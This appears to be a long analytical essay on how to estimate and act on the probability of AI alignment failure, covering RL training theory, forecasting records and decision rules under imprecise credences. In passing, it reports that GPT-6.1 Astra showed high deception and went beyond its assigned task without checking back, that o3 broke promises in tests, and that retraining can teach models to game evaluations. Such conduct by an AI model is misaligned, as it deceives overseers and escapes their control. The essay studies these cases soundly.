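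*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for one common method of reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a share π of a model's attempts and scores better than average by an amount A, then each batch of training increases its weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

k × π × A

where k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains a fifth as much per batch as one that appears in 10% with an advantage of 1. The report compares predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and finds that using both quantities predicts how behaviours change better than using the starting share alone.

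This is progress on forecasting a developer's next model, at least for behaviours that somebody has thought to measure, but rare behaviours are still hard to forecast. If testers see no example in 1,000 attempts, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, or as low as 0.001%. The testers couldn't tell these two cases apart, yet by the formula the behaviour would initially gain weight 300 times faster in the first.

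Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe changes in gene frequency. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and training gives correct answers three times the weight of wrong ones. Boastful wording appears in 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it appears in 50% overall. After reweighting, it appears in 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, even though wording played no part in the grading. The equation accounts for the change exactly, but it requires knowing how often boasting and correctness occur together, and it can't supply that number for a model that nobody has trained.

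*Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier and simpler model, has the same limitation. In that model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. The result therefore depends on how likely the AI was to reason about reward at the start. Nobody knows that probability for future systems, so the theory can't on its own tell us how likely reward-seeking is to win out in them.

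Researchers also can't yet explain some behaviour in existing models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied what happens when Google DeepMind researchers remove bad examples from fine-tuning data, and found that the unwanted behaviour often survives. In some cases, having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data pass on the behaviour to the model.

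Deriving odds for far more capable systems from any of these theories requires assuming that the relevant traits are already known and measurable, that training still works in roughly the same way, and that behaviour under a grader predicts behaviour without one. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because "advantage" in the formula means advantage as measured by the grader.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

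In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna earlier that month.

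One could count this as one failure in four, as one in two by including only the Astra models, or as a much lower rate by including every model OpenAI has released. The rate also depends on the pass mark, which the company sets and can change, and on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of failing, a developer would have a 75% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 98% chance of passing within three. Retraining a model until it passes may also teach it to pass the test without fixing the problem the test is meant to detect.

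People on both sides of the argument about alignment difficulty can cite this case. A leading developer's methods produced a model that deceived people more than the company would accept, but the company's tests caught the problem and the company acted on the result. Of the four layers of protection, oversight did well even though alignment did badly. Expecting alignment to do as badly in far more capable systems means assuming that alignment methods won't improve fast enough, while expecting oversight to do as well means assuming that such systems will still fail where testers can see it.

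### How far each claim supports a number

A credal set shows how much the past cases contribute. Suppose its members start with estimated failure rates from 0.02 to 0.60, and each estimate has the same weight as ten observed cases. Højmark and colleagues ran the promise test about 300 times per condition. If the late version of o3 broke its promise in 261 of 300 runs, the lowest estimate rises to (0.2 + 261) / 310 and the highest to (6 + 261) / 310. The range shrinks from 0.02–0.60 to 0.84–0.86.

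So the dispute between single numbers and ranges hardly matters for a current model on a fixed test. The weight of ten is arbitrary, and someone who used a hundred, and so updated more slowly, would still have a range of 0.66 to 0.80. But they could run the test another few thousand times and end up close to everyone else.

The evidence on the chance of a huge asteroid impact also supports something close to a single number, even though it comes from a well-understood extrapolation rather than repeated trials. The evidence doesn't support a similarly precise number for humanity's chance of surviving such an impact, which depends on politics and engineering as well as physics.

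For a developer's next model, the same calculation with one failure in four cases gives a narrower range, about 0.09 to 0.50. Theories like the one in *Beam Model Technical Report* should narrow it further for behaviours that developers already measure. A forecaster at the company who knows the training recipe and the latest test results might reasonably give one number. An outsider knows much less and can defend a range more easily. Both should state the pass mark and how much safety training they expect the developer to do.

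The calculation leaves the range for systems far more capable than people at 0.02 to 0.60, because there are no cases to count. The 2026 results do make some extreme views harder to hold. o3's broken promises and GPT-6.1 Astra's deception are hard to reconcile with the view that current methods already solve the problem, and if failure were certain, it would be hard to explain why so many measurable failures respond to a modest amount of work. Between those extremes, the choice of a number depends mostly on the assumptions used to extend these results to far more capable systems, and the results don't show which assumptions are right. A credence of 0.10 is consistent with the evidence, but a person who holds it can't claim that the evidence supports it better than 0.03 or 0.40.

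Researchers will be able to test some of those assumptions long before such systems exist. Within a year or two, they could find out whether reward-seeking survives full safety training and whether it appears in other companies' models. They can give useful probabilities for those results now, even if they decline to give one for alignment as a whole.

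## What forecasting records show about precise estimates

People sometimes trust a number that a forecaster can't fully explain if the forecaster's earlier estimates were accurate. A good track record might similarly support a credence of 0.10 in alignment failure, even though the evidence on alignment doesn't single out that number. This would require that exact percentages contain information that vaguer answers lack, and that the forecaster's skill extends to questions about alignment.

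### Rounding off geopolitical forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that it had about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tells this story and tests whether exact percentages in foreign policy are more accurate than broad categories or only look more rigorous.

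Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters. Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the midpoint of a broader category and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

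| | Brier score before rounding | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15% worse |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so even the untrained volunteers had some predictive skill. The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their original scores were so low, and partly because a few questions raise the average. Their median loss was 10.2% with seven categories and 141.7% with two.

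Rounding does the most damage near 0 and 1. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and a forecast of 7% has an expected score of 0.0135, which is 36% worse. For an event with a 44% chance, the same six-point error makes the expected score only 1.5% worse. But a very low forecast improves a score only if it is accurate. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding all forecasts below about 14% to 7% made superforecasters' scores 32% worse at the median. For forecasters as a whole, it made the median score slightly better, which suggests that most people's very low forecasts were no more informative than 7%.

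The study is good evidence against the view that percentages add nothing to forecasts about world politics. It doesn't compare single numbers with credal sets, though, because a rounded forecast is still a single number. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 categories of probability, each roughly nine percentage points wide. A defender of ranges can accept that result and hold a credence of 0.31 to 0.39 on a question about world politics. A range from 0.02 to 0.60 on the same question is harder to defend, because it ignores distinctions that good forecasters have shown they can make.

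Volunteers made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer periods within their data, but they don't extend these results to forecasts over several years. They also found that practice, teamwork and an hour of training were associated with finer distinctions between probabilities, whereas education and numeracy scores weren't. But people who forecast the alignment of systems far more capable than themselves can't practise on similar questions that have already been answered.

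### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked about much longer periods. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organizers offered money for persuading others because they wanted participants to explain their forecasts. For the long-range questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

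These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts. Stubbornness could explain this, but the groups could also have stayed apart if everyone had updated perfectly. The experts' median odds of extinction are about eight times the superforecasters'. If both groups learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it points towards extinction, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the same amount, so the eightfold gap remains. It would close only if the groups interpreted the evidence differently or one of them abandoned its starting estimate.

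Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that reciprocal scoring helps. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict others' answers. Now that the medians are public, a participant in a future tournament could start from them. The estimates might then converge without anyone learning more about AI.

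A smaller follow-up in April and May 2023 brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the sources of their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) explores the limits of adversarial collaboration.

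The gap between the two groups was much smaller over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median estimates of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics for severe harm from AI within the next thousand years. That question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They still suggest that many of the sceptics expected AI to become dangerous later, and weren't confident that people would keep it safe indefinitely. Someone who sees only the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% could easily mistake it for confidence that alignment is easy.

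### How the short-range forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and much more carbon capture than there turned out to be.

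Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than continuing the trend.

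The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views on long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. If the more accurate participants had all put the risk of extinction at about 1%, say, that would have been some reason to prefer 1% to 10%. The check used few questions and the participants' scores were similar, so it could have missed a modest relationship, but for now accuracy on short-range questions gives no reason to prefer either side's estimates.

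The experts' better results on the four AI questions give only limited support to their 3%. All four questions depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so they come closer to one test than to four. They also concern how soon powerful AI will arrive, and a person could predict that correctly but still be wrong about whether developers can align it.

### Detecting exaggerated risks

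Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that they never go below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better.

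If the cautious forecaster's minimum is ε, it affects only a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, it worsens the expected score by an amount proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so the average loss over all questions is proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck also affects the averages, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Making that effect smaller than the loss takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

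| Lowest probability the cautious forecaster gives | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1 million |

Nobody will ever make a hundred million scored forecasts. Even ten thousand is a lot for one person, since the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project averaged about 485 each. But a large tournament could reach the figures for a minimum of 10%, and there are easier ways to detect the error.

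One way to need fewer questions is to give both forecasters the same ones. Their scores then differ only on events below the minimum, so luck on the other questions cancels out. Under either score, the number needed falls to around 100,000 for a minimum of 1%, and around 1,000 for a minimum of 10%. An even simpler way is to count how often the unlikely events happen. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of 29 unrelated events that almost never happen. If 10% were right, the chance that none of them occurred would be only about 5%. For a forecaster who says 1%, the same test takes about 300 events.

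The rounding study did something similar with real forecasts. It rounded all of the superforecasters' estimates below 14% to 7%, which made their forecasts resemble the cautious forecaster's, and 380 questions were enough to show the loss of accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation is therefore a strong objection to using track records to choose between a risk of 1% and one of 0.01%, but a weak objection to estimates like Hubinger's ">10%". A person who habitually said 10% about things that practically never happen would soon have a visibly bad record. However, a good record can't show that the same person's 10% is right for AI, where there are no similar past cases.

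Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect inflated estimates. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who assigns a probability of 0 to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the range. In a footnote, they correct this to the mean. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% would then report about 5%. That is also the number to use when calculating expected values, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted the estimate.

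Short records can also favor forecasters who ignore rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it has an 82% chance of not happening in the next ten years. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. This is one reason to agree with Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Organizers choose them for their results over months, which may include some luck of this kind.

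### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI capabilities now have a longer record, and most were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

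The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Todd also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September.

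Todd identified two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but many of the forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. Todd had also missed that a move from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts. Other forecasters had sometimes been close before then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, though the respondents underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points.

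Precise forecasts improve in these conditions, where the answers arrive within a year or two and forecasters can see which assumption failed. Even so, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

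Underestimating AI progress can lead forecasters to underestimate the danger as well. In the earlier example with three factors, a higher chance that developers build powerful AI raises the risk of catastrophe in proportion, even if the chance that alignment fails stays at 0.1. But past errors about progress don't show whether the 0.1 should be higher or lower. Faster progress leaves people less time to solve alignment, and it also makes AI systems more useful for alignment research. A forecaster who underestimated what AI can do in mathematics may have underestimated both effects.

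Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasting success in one area is weak evidence of success in another, even within AI. The scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. How developers and governments will respond to warning signs is largely a political question. Nardo also credits the same group of forecasters with predicting misalignment by conceptual reasoning. That success gives their views on alignment some weight, but correctly predicting that a problem will appear doesn't show how likely people are to fail to fix it.

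### Whether the skill carries over to alignment

Gregory Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that people should give their exact best guess even when they are very unsure of it. If someone's best guess is 0.37, replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" removes information. Lewis recommends keeping the 0.37 and saying how much it might change, for instance by a factor of two after an hour's thought.

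The rounding study supports this as advice on reporting, at least for people who forecast well. Lewis also makes a stronger claim, which DiGiovanni quotes in *Should you go with your best guess?* People's precise guesses about hard geopolitical questions are better than chance, and Lewis thinks a similar way of thinking will also produce guesses about which actions tend to do good that are better than nothing, because the two tasks pose similar challenges.

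DiGiovanni replies that beating chance is the wrong test for ranges, since a person with an imprecise credence isn't choosing a number at random. Someone who gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 also does better than chance if the event happens. DiGiovanni accepts that very wide ranges would waste information in geopolitics, but doubts that the same is true for the distant future. Nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are well calibrated about the distant future, and forecasts about it involve long, unprecedented chains of cause and effect. Relying on their geopolitical record therefore requires a belief about how far their skill transfers, which DiGiovanni thinks should itself be imprecise.

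Lewis could answer that some transfer is likely. Good forecasters update on evidence, look for comparable cases and notice when their probabilities don't add up, and these habits help with unfamiliar questions. The 2022 tournament gives this answer only limited support. Its participants easily beat the public on questions from several fields, which suggests a general skill, but they did worse than a forecast that nothing would change. That forecast is no help with alignment, because "nothing changes" could mean that today's rate of failure continues or that people continue to catch failures in time, and these lead to very different predictions.

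Forecasting accuracy also depends on the form of the question. "Alignment fails, given that developers build powerful AI" is a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional ones about a year earlier. Forecasting what difference a policy makes is harder still, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. The institute is studying this with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a safety programme for advanced AI.

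Small uncertainties about separate factors also compound, as DiGiovanni points out. Suppose a forecaster could narrow each of the three factors in the risk estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, about as finely as superforecasters judged questions a few months ahead. The chance that developers build powerful AI might be 75% to 85%, the chance that alignment fails 5% to 15%, and the chance that nobody stops the failure 45% to 55%. The risk of catastrophe could then range from 1.7% to 7%. Most of that fourfold spread comes from alignment, the factor forecasters have the least practice judging.

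## Decision rules when there is no single probability

People with a precise credence usually maximize expected value, but people with a range of credences can follow any of several decision rules. Two of them may therefore hold the same beliefs, want the same things and still choose differently.

### A worked choice

Suppose a government has to decide about a project to build AI far more capable than today's. It can let the project proceed, approve it only if the developer meets a set standard of safety evidence, or halt it. In this example, p is the probability that alignment is hard, and all the numbers are invented.

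| Option | Value if alignment is not hard | Value if it is hard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −100 | 10 − 110p |
| Conditional approval | 7 | −20 | 7 − 27p |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halting has a value of zero, so the 10 and the 7 are benefits that a halt would give up. If the developer met the standard 70% of the time when alignment is not hard and 20% of the time when it is, and the government halted the project otherwise, conditional approval would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the first case and 0.2 × −100 = −20 in the second. The example assumes that the government's choice doesn't affect p and that a halt does neither good nor harm, though people disagree about whether halting lowers the risk.

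With a single credence p, proceeding has the highest expected value if p is below 0.036, conditional approval if p is between 0.036 and 0.259, and halting if p is above 0.259. At p = 0.10, for instance, conditional approval has an expected value of 4.3, compared with 0 for halting and −1 for proceeding.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe the main worry about choosing this way, which is that a policy that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. An official whose best guess is 0.03 would let the project proceed, for an expected gain of only 0.5 units over conditional approval. If the probability is 0.40 instead, the same decision is about 30 units worse than conditional approval. The official has reason to care about this if they picked 0.03 from a wide range of equally defensible numbers, but not if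 they are sure of it.

Suppose the government's credence runs from 0.01 to 0.40. The next table shows what it would choose under each of the main rules, with this range and with a narrower one of 0.05 to 0.20.

| Rule | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if one alternative is better at every probability | Any of the three | Conditional approval |
| E-admissibility: allow an option only if it is best at some probability | Any of the three | Conditional approval |
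| Worst case: choose the highest minimum expected value | Halt | Conditional approval |
| Minimax regret: choose the smallest maximum shortfall from the best option | Conditional approval | Conditional approval |
| Hurwicz: weigh the worst case against the best | Depends on the weight | Conditional approval |
| Robust satisficing: reach an expected value of −5 at as many probabilities as possible | Conditional approval or halt | Conditional approval or halt |

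### Permissive rules

Walley defended maximality, while E-admissibility goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and to Levi. Both rules allow all three options on the wide range, because each option is best at some probability in that range.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are more than two options. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Among the available bets, one pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a safe bet pays 2.35 either way. The first bet is better than the safe bet if the chance of heads is below 41%, and the second is better if it is above 35%, so the safe bet is never best. E-admissibility therefore excludes it, but maximality allows it because no single bet is better across the whole range.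 Someone who chose randomly between the first two bets, with a 20% chance of taking the first and an 80% chance of taking the second, would expect 2.4 however the coin landed, which is more than the safe bet pays. Troffaes suggests that this counts against maximality.

Both rules are usually criticized for permitting too many options. They permit proceeding even though it is best only at probabilities below 0.036, about 7% of the government's range, and does more harm than good on average at every probability above 0.091. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a few members of the credal set can be enough to keep an option permissible, however many others count against it. These are also the rules that let people refuse both of Elga's bets.

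Few people dispute what the rules exclude. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that choosing an option that is worse than some alternative on every probability in the set would seem like a bad idea. People disagree about how to choose among the remaining options. Some philosophers think that rationality places no further constraints on the choice. Others suggest keeping to the status quo, postponing the decision or choosing at random. The status quo is a poor guide here because it could mean either letting the developer continue or keeping a world without such powerful AI. Gilboa and three other economists proposed choosing the option that is better on every probability in the set where there is one, and using the worst-case rule otherwise, which in this example means halting.

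### When the range is narrow enough

If the credence p ranges from 0.05 to 0.20, conditional approval has the highest expected value throughout the range. At 0.05 its expected value is 5.65, compared with 4.5 for proceeding, and at 0.20 it is 1.6, compared with 0 for halting. Someone who thinks p is 0.06 and someone who thinks it is 0.19 should therefore make the same choice, and a person who can't decide between those numbers only needs to know that p is between 0.036 and 0.259.

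An adviser who reported only the range of expected values for each option could hide this agreement. Proceeding is worth between −12 and 4.5, and conditional approval between 1.6 and 5.65. Proceeding reaches 4.5 only when p is 0.05, and at that probability conditional approval is worth 5.65, so the overlap between the ranges does not show that proceeding could be better. The adviser should compare the options at each probability.

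The wide range doesn't allow this, and the remaining rules are attempts to choose anyway.

### The worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the axioms for maximin, the worst-case rule from the replies to Elga, which chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. On the wide range, the lowest expected values are −34 for proceeding, −3.8 for conditional approval and 0 for halting, so the government halts. The rule also explains why people avoid unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn. Hill points out that it satisfies completeness but violates the sure-thing principle, while maximality does the reverse.

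Only the upper end of the range matters in this example. The government would halt even if the lower end were 0.0001, but it would grant conditional approval if the upper end were 0.25. More precise beliefs can therefore replace one choice with another, whereas under the permissive rules they can only remove options from the list.

Hill discusses the common objection that the rule is too cautious. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown ratio, and someone's credence in drawing black ranges from 0 to 1. Under the rule, that person would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. Defenders answer that a person's credal set can be narrower than the full range consistent with the information. If it runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the unknown urn is the better bet.

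A drawback of this answer is that the set of probabilities can reflect a person's attitude to uncertainty as well as their beliefs. Economists have proved that if two people use the worst-case rule and value outcomes alike, the first is more averse to uncertainty than the second exactly when the first person's set includes the second's. So if an official's choices fit a range of 0.01 to 0.40, an observer can't tell whether the official thinks the evidence is thin or simply dislikes unknown odds. Hill thinks this matters for public decisions, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values.

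A milder version of the rule, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini published in 2006, gives less weight to some probabilities by adding a bonus to the expected values they produce. Suppose the government adds 5 units at every probability outside 0.05 to 0.20. The lowest figure for conditional approval is now −3.8 + 5 = 1.2, and the lowest for halting is still 0, so the government grants conditional approval. Any bonus above 3.8 has this effect, but the rule doesn't specify its size.

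### Soares's case against the worst-case rule

Nate Soares rejects the rule "maximize minimum expected utility" (MMEU) in *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule*. Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to a person, not how much money it brings. Soares argues that the rule doesn't even provide the caution that attracts people to it.

In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

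| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average gain $5) | Gain $10 |

Suppose the player doesn't know how likely each box is, but knows the odds inside them. The lowest expected gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to dollars therefore opens drawer A and almost certainly loses $1,000, even though drawer B guarantees a profit. The rule makes people cautious about which box they face but leaves them as willing as anyone else to gamble on known odds.

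Soares thinks people should express caution through the values they assign to outcomes. A person who would suffer badly from losing $1,000 should count that loss as worse than its dollar amount, and then maximize expected value as usual. But someone using the worst-case rule can revalue the loss in the same way, and would then open drawer B. The game is a good objection to using the rule in place of ordinary caution about known risks, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong for unknown risks.

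Soares's remedy settles only part of the government's choice. Suppose officials decide that they have undervalued the harm from proceeding when alignment is hard, and change it from −100 to −1,000 while keeping the other values the same. Proceeding is then worse than conditional approval at every probability above 0.003, which includes the whole range, so the officials can rule it out without a special rule for uncertainty. They still can't choose between conditional approval and halting, because that depends on whether p is above or below 0.259.

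His other main example is a tennis match that has already finished. One player was far better than the other, but a spectator has no idea which, so the spectator's credence that Anabel, one of the players, won covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A bookmaker offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the spectator picks. The lowest expected gain from a $1 bet on either player is −$1, so under the worst-case rule the spectator refuses to bet.

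Much of this absurdity comes from using the full range from 0 to 1. If the range ran from 0.01 to 0.99, the spectator would accept any odds better than 99 to 1. Even with the full range, the spectator could plan to toss a coin and bet on Anabel if it landed heads and on her opponent if it landed tails. That plan has an even chance of winning, whoever won the match. But once the coin has landed, the lowest expected gain is −$1 again, so this plan, like the one for the painted coin, works only if the spectator sticks to it in violation of the rule.

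Soares accepts the rule as a rough guide for overconfident people and recommends playing defensively against a real adversary, but he rejects assuming an adversary when there is none. Computer scientists nevertheless use that assumption to design learning algorithms. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) studies a player who repeatedly chooses among actions. Each action has its own credal set, which the player doesn't know at first, and an adversary picks the probabilities from that set. For some kinds of problem, Kosoy proves a limit on how far the player's total winnings can fall short of what someone who knew the sets could guarantee. So a player can reason about the worst case and still learn from experience. But the guarantee concerns many rounds of play, and the government has only one decision to make.

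### Regret

Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951. An option's regret at a given probability is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option at that probability. On the wide range, proceeding has a maximum regret of 34, at a probability of 0.40, where halting is best. Halting has a maximum regret of 8.9, at 0.01, where proceeding is best. Conditional approval has the smallest maximum regret, 3.8, so the government chooses it.

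The result seems sensible, because conditional approval is never much worse than the best choice. It is also less sensitive to the upper end of the range than the worst-case result is. The upper end would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.59 before halting had the smaller maximum regret.

However, adding an option that the government would reject can change its decision. Suppose it could also fund a crash programme of defences, worth −10 if alignment is not hard and 35 if it is. If the probability that alignment is hard is 0.40, the programme is worth 8, which raises the maximum regret of conditional approval to 11.8, while that of halting stays at 8.9. The government rejects the programme, whose maximum regret is 18.45, but having the option makes it switch from conditional approval to halting.

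Lempert and colleagues usually judge policies by regret, and they defend this choice by arguing that decision-makers don't want to look foolish later for having passed over a better option. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the problem of irrelevant options. They add that regret is a bad measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero, but people would still call the outcome a catastrophe.

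### Weighing the worst against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker gives the lowest expected value a weight between 0 and 1, gives the highest the remaining weight, and adds the weighted values. With a weight of 0.5 on the worst case, conditional approval scores 0.5 × −3.8 + 0.5 × 6.73, or about 1.5, and proceeding scores about −12.6. The government proceeds if the weight on the worst case is below about 0.07, grants conditional approval if it is between 0.07 and 0.64, and halts if it is above 0.64.

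The government still has to choose how much weight to give the worst case. In this example, proceeding and conditional approval both do worst at 0.40 and best at 0.01, and the value of halting never changes. Giving the worst case a weight of *w* is therefore equivalent to adopting a single credence of 0.01 + 0.39*w*. A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to a credence of 0.205, so a government that found it arbitrary to choose that credence gains nothing by choosing the weight instead. In choices like Ellsberg's, where different bets do badly at different ends of the range, the two methods can lead to different choices.

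Mogensen and Thorstad also object that Hurwicz's rule, like the worst-case rule, depends only on the extremes. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well if markets work perfectly and about equally badly if they fail severely, but one does much better if markets fail moderately. That policy is plainly preferable, yet Hurwicz's rule rates the two nearly equal, and a tiny advantage at one extreme could make it favor the other policy.

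### Robust decision making and robust satisficing

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for problems of deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a 2000 study of climate policy, in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two.

Robalino and Lempert built a simulated economy in which people with different preferences decide what energy to use. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and used a search algorithm to find 1,611 combinations of values that represented the possibilities reasonably well. To keep the results manageable, they varied only the five quantities that mattered most, then calculated each policy's regret in every scenario. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either new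 technologies became cheaper with scale or people learned about them by using them. Finally, they searched the full set of possibilities for cases that would overturn these conclusions.

Used this way, the method mainly shows which assumptions a decision depends on. Lempert and colleagues have written that it doesn't determine the best strategy, but they also recommend a rule for choosing a strategy. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this rule robust satisficing. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances.

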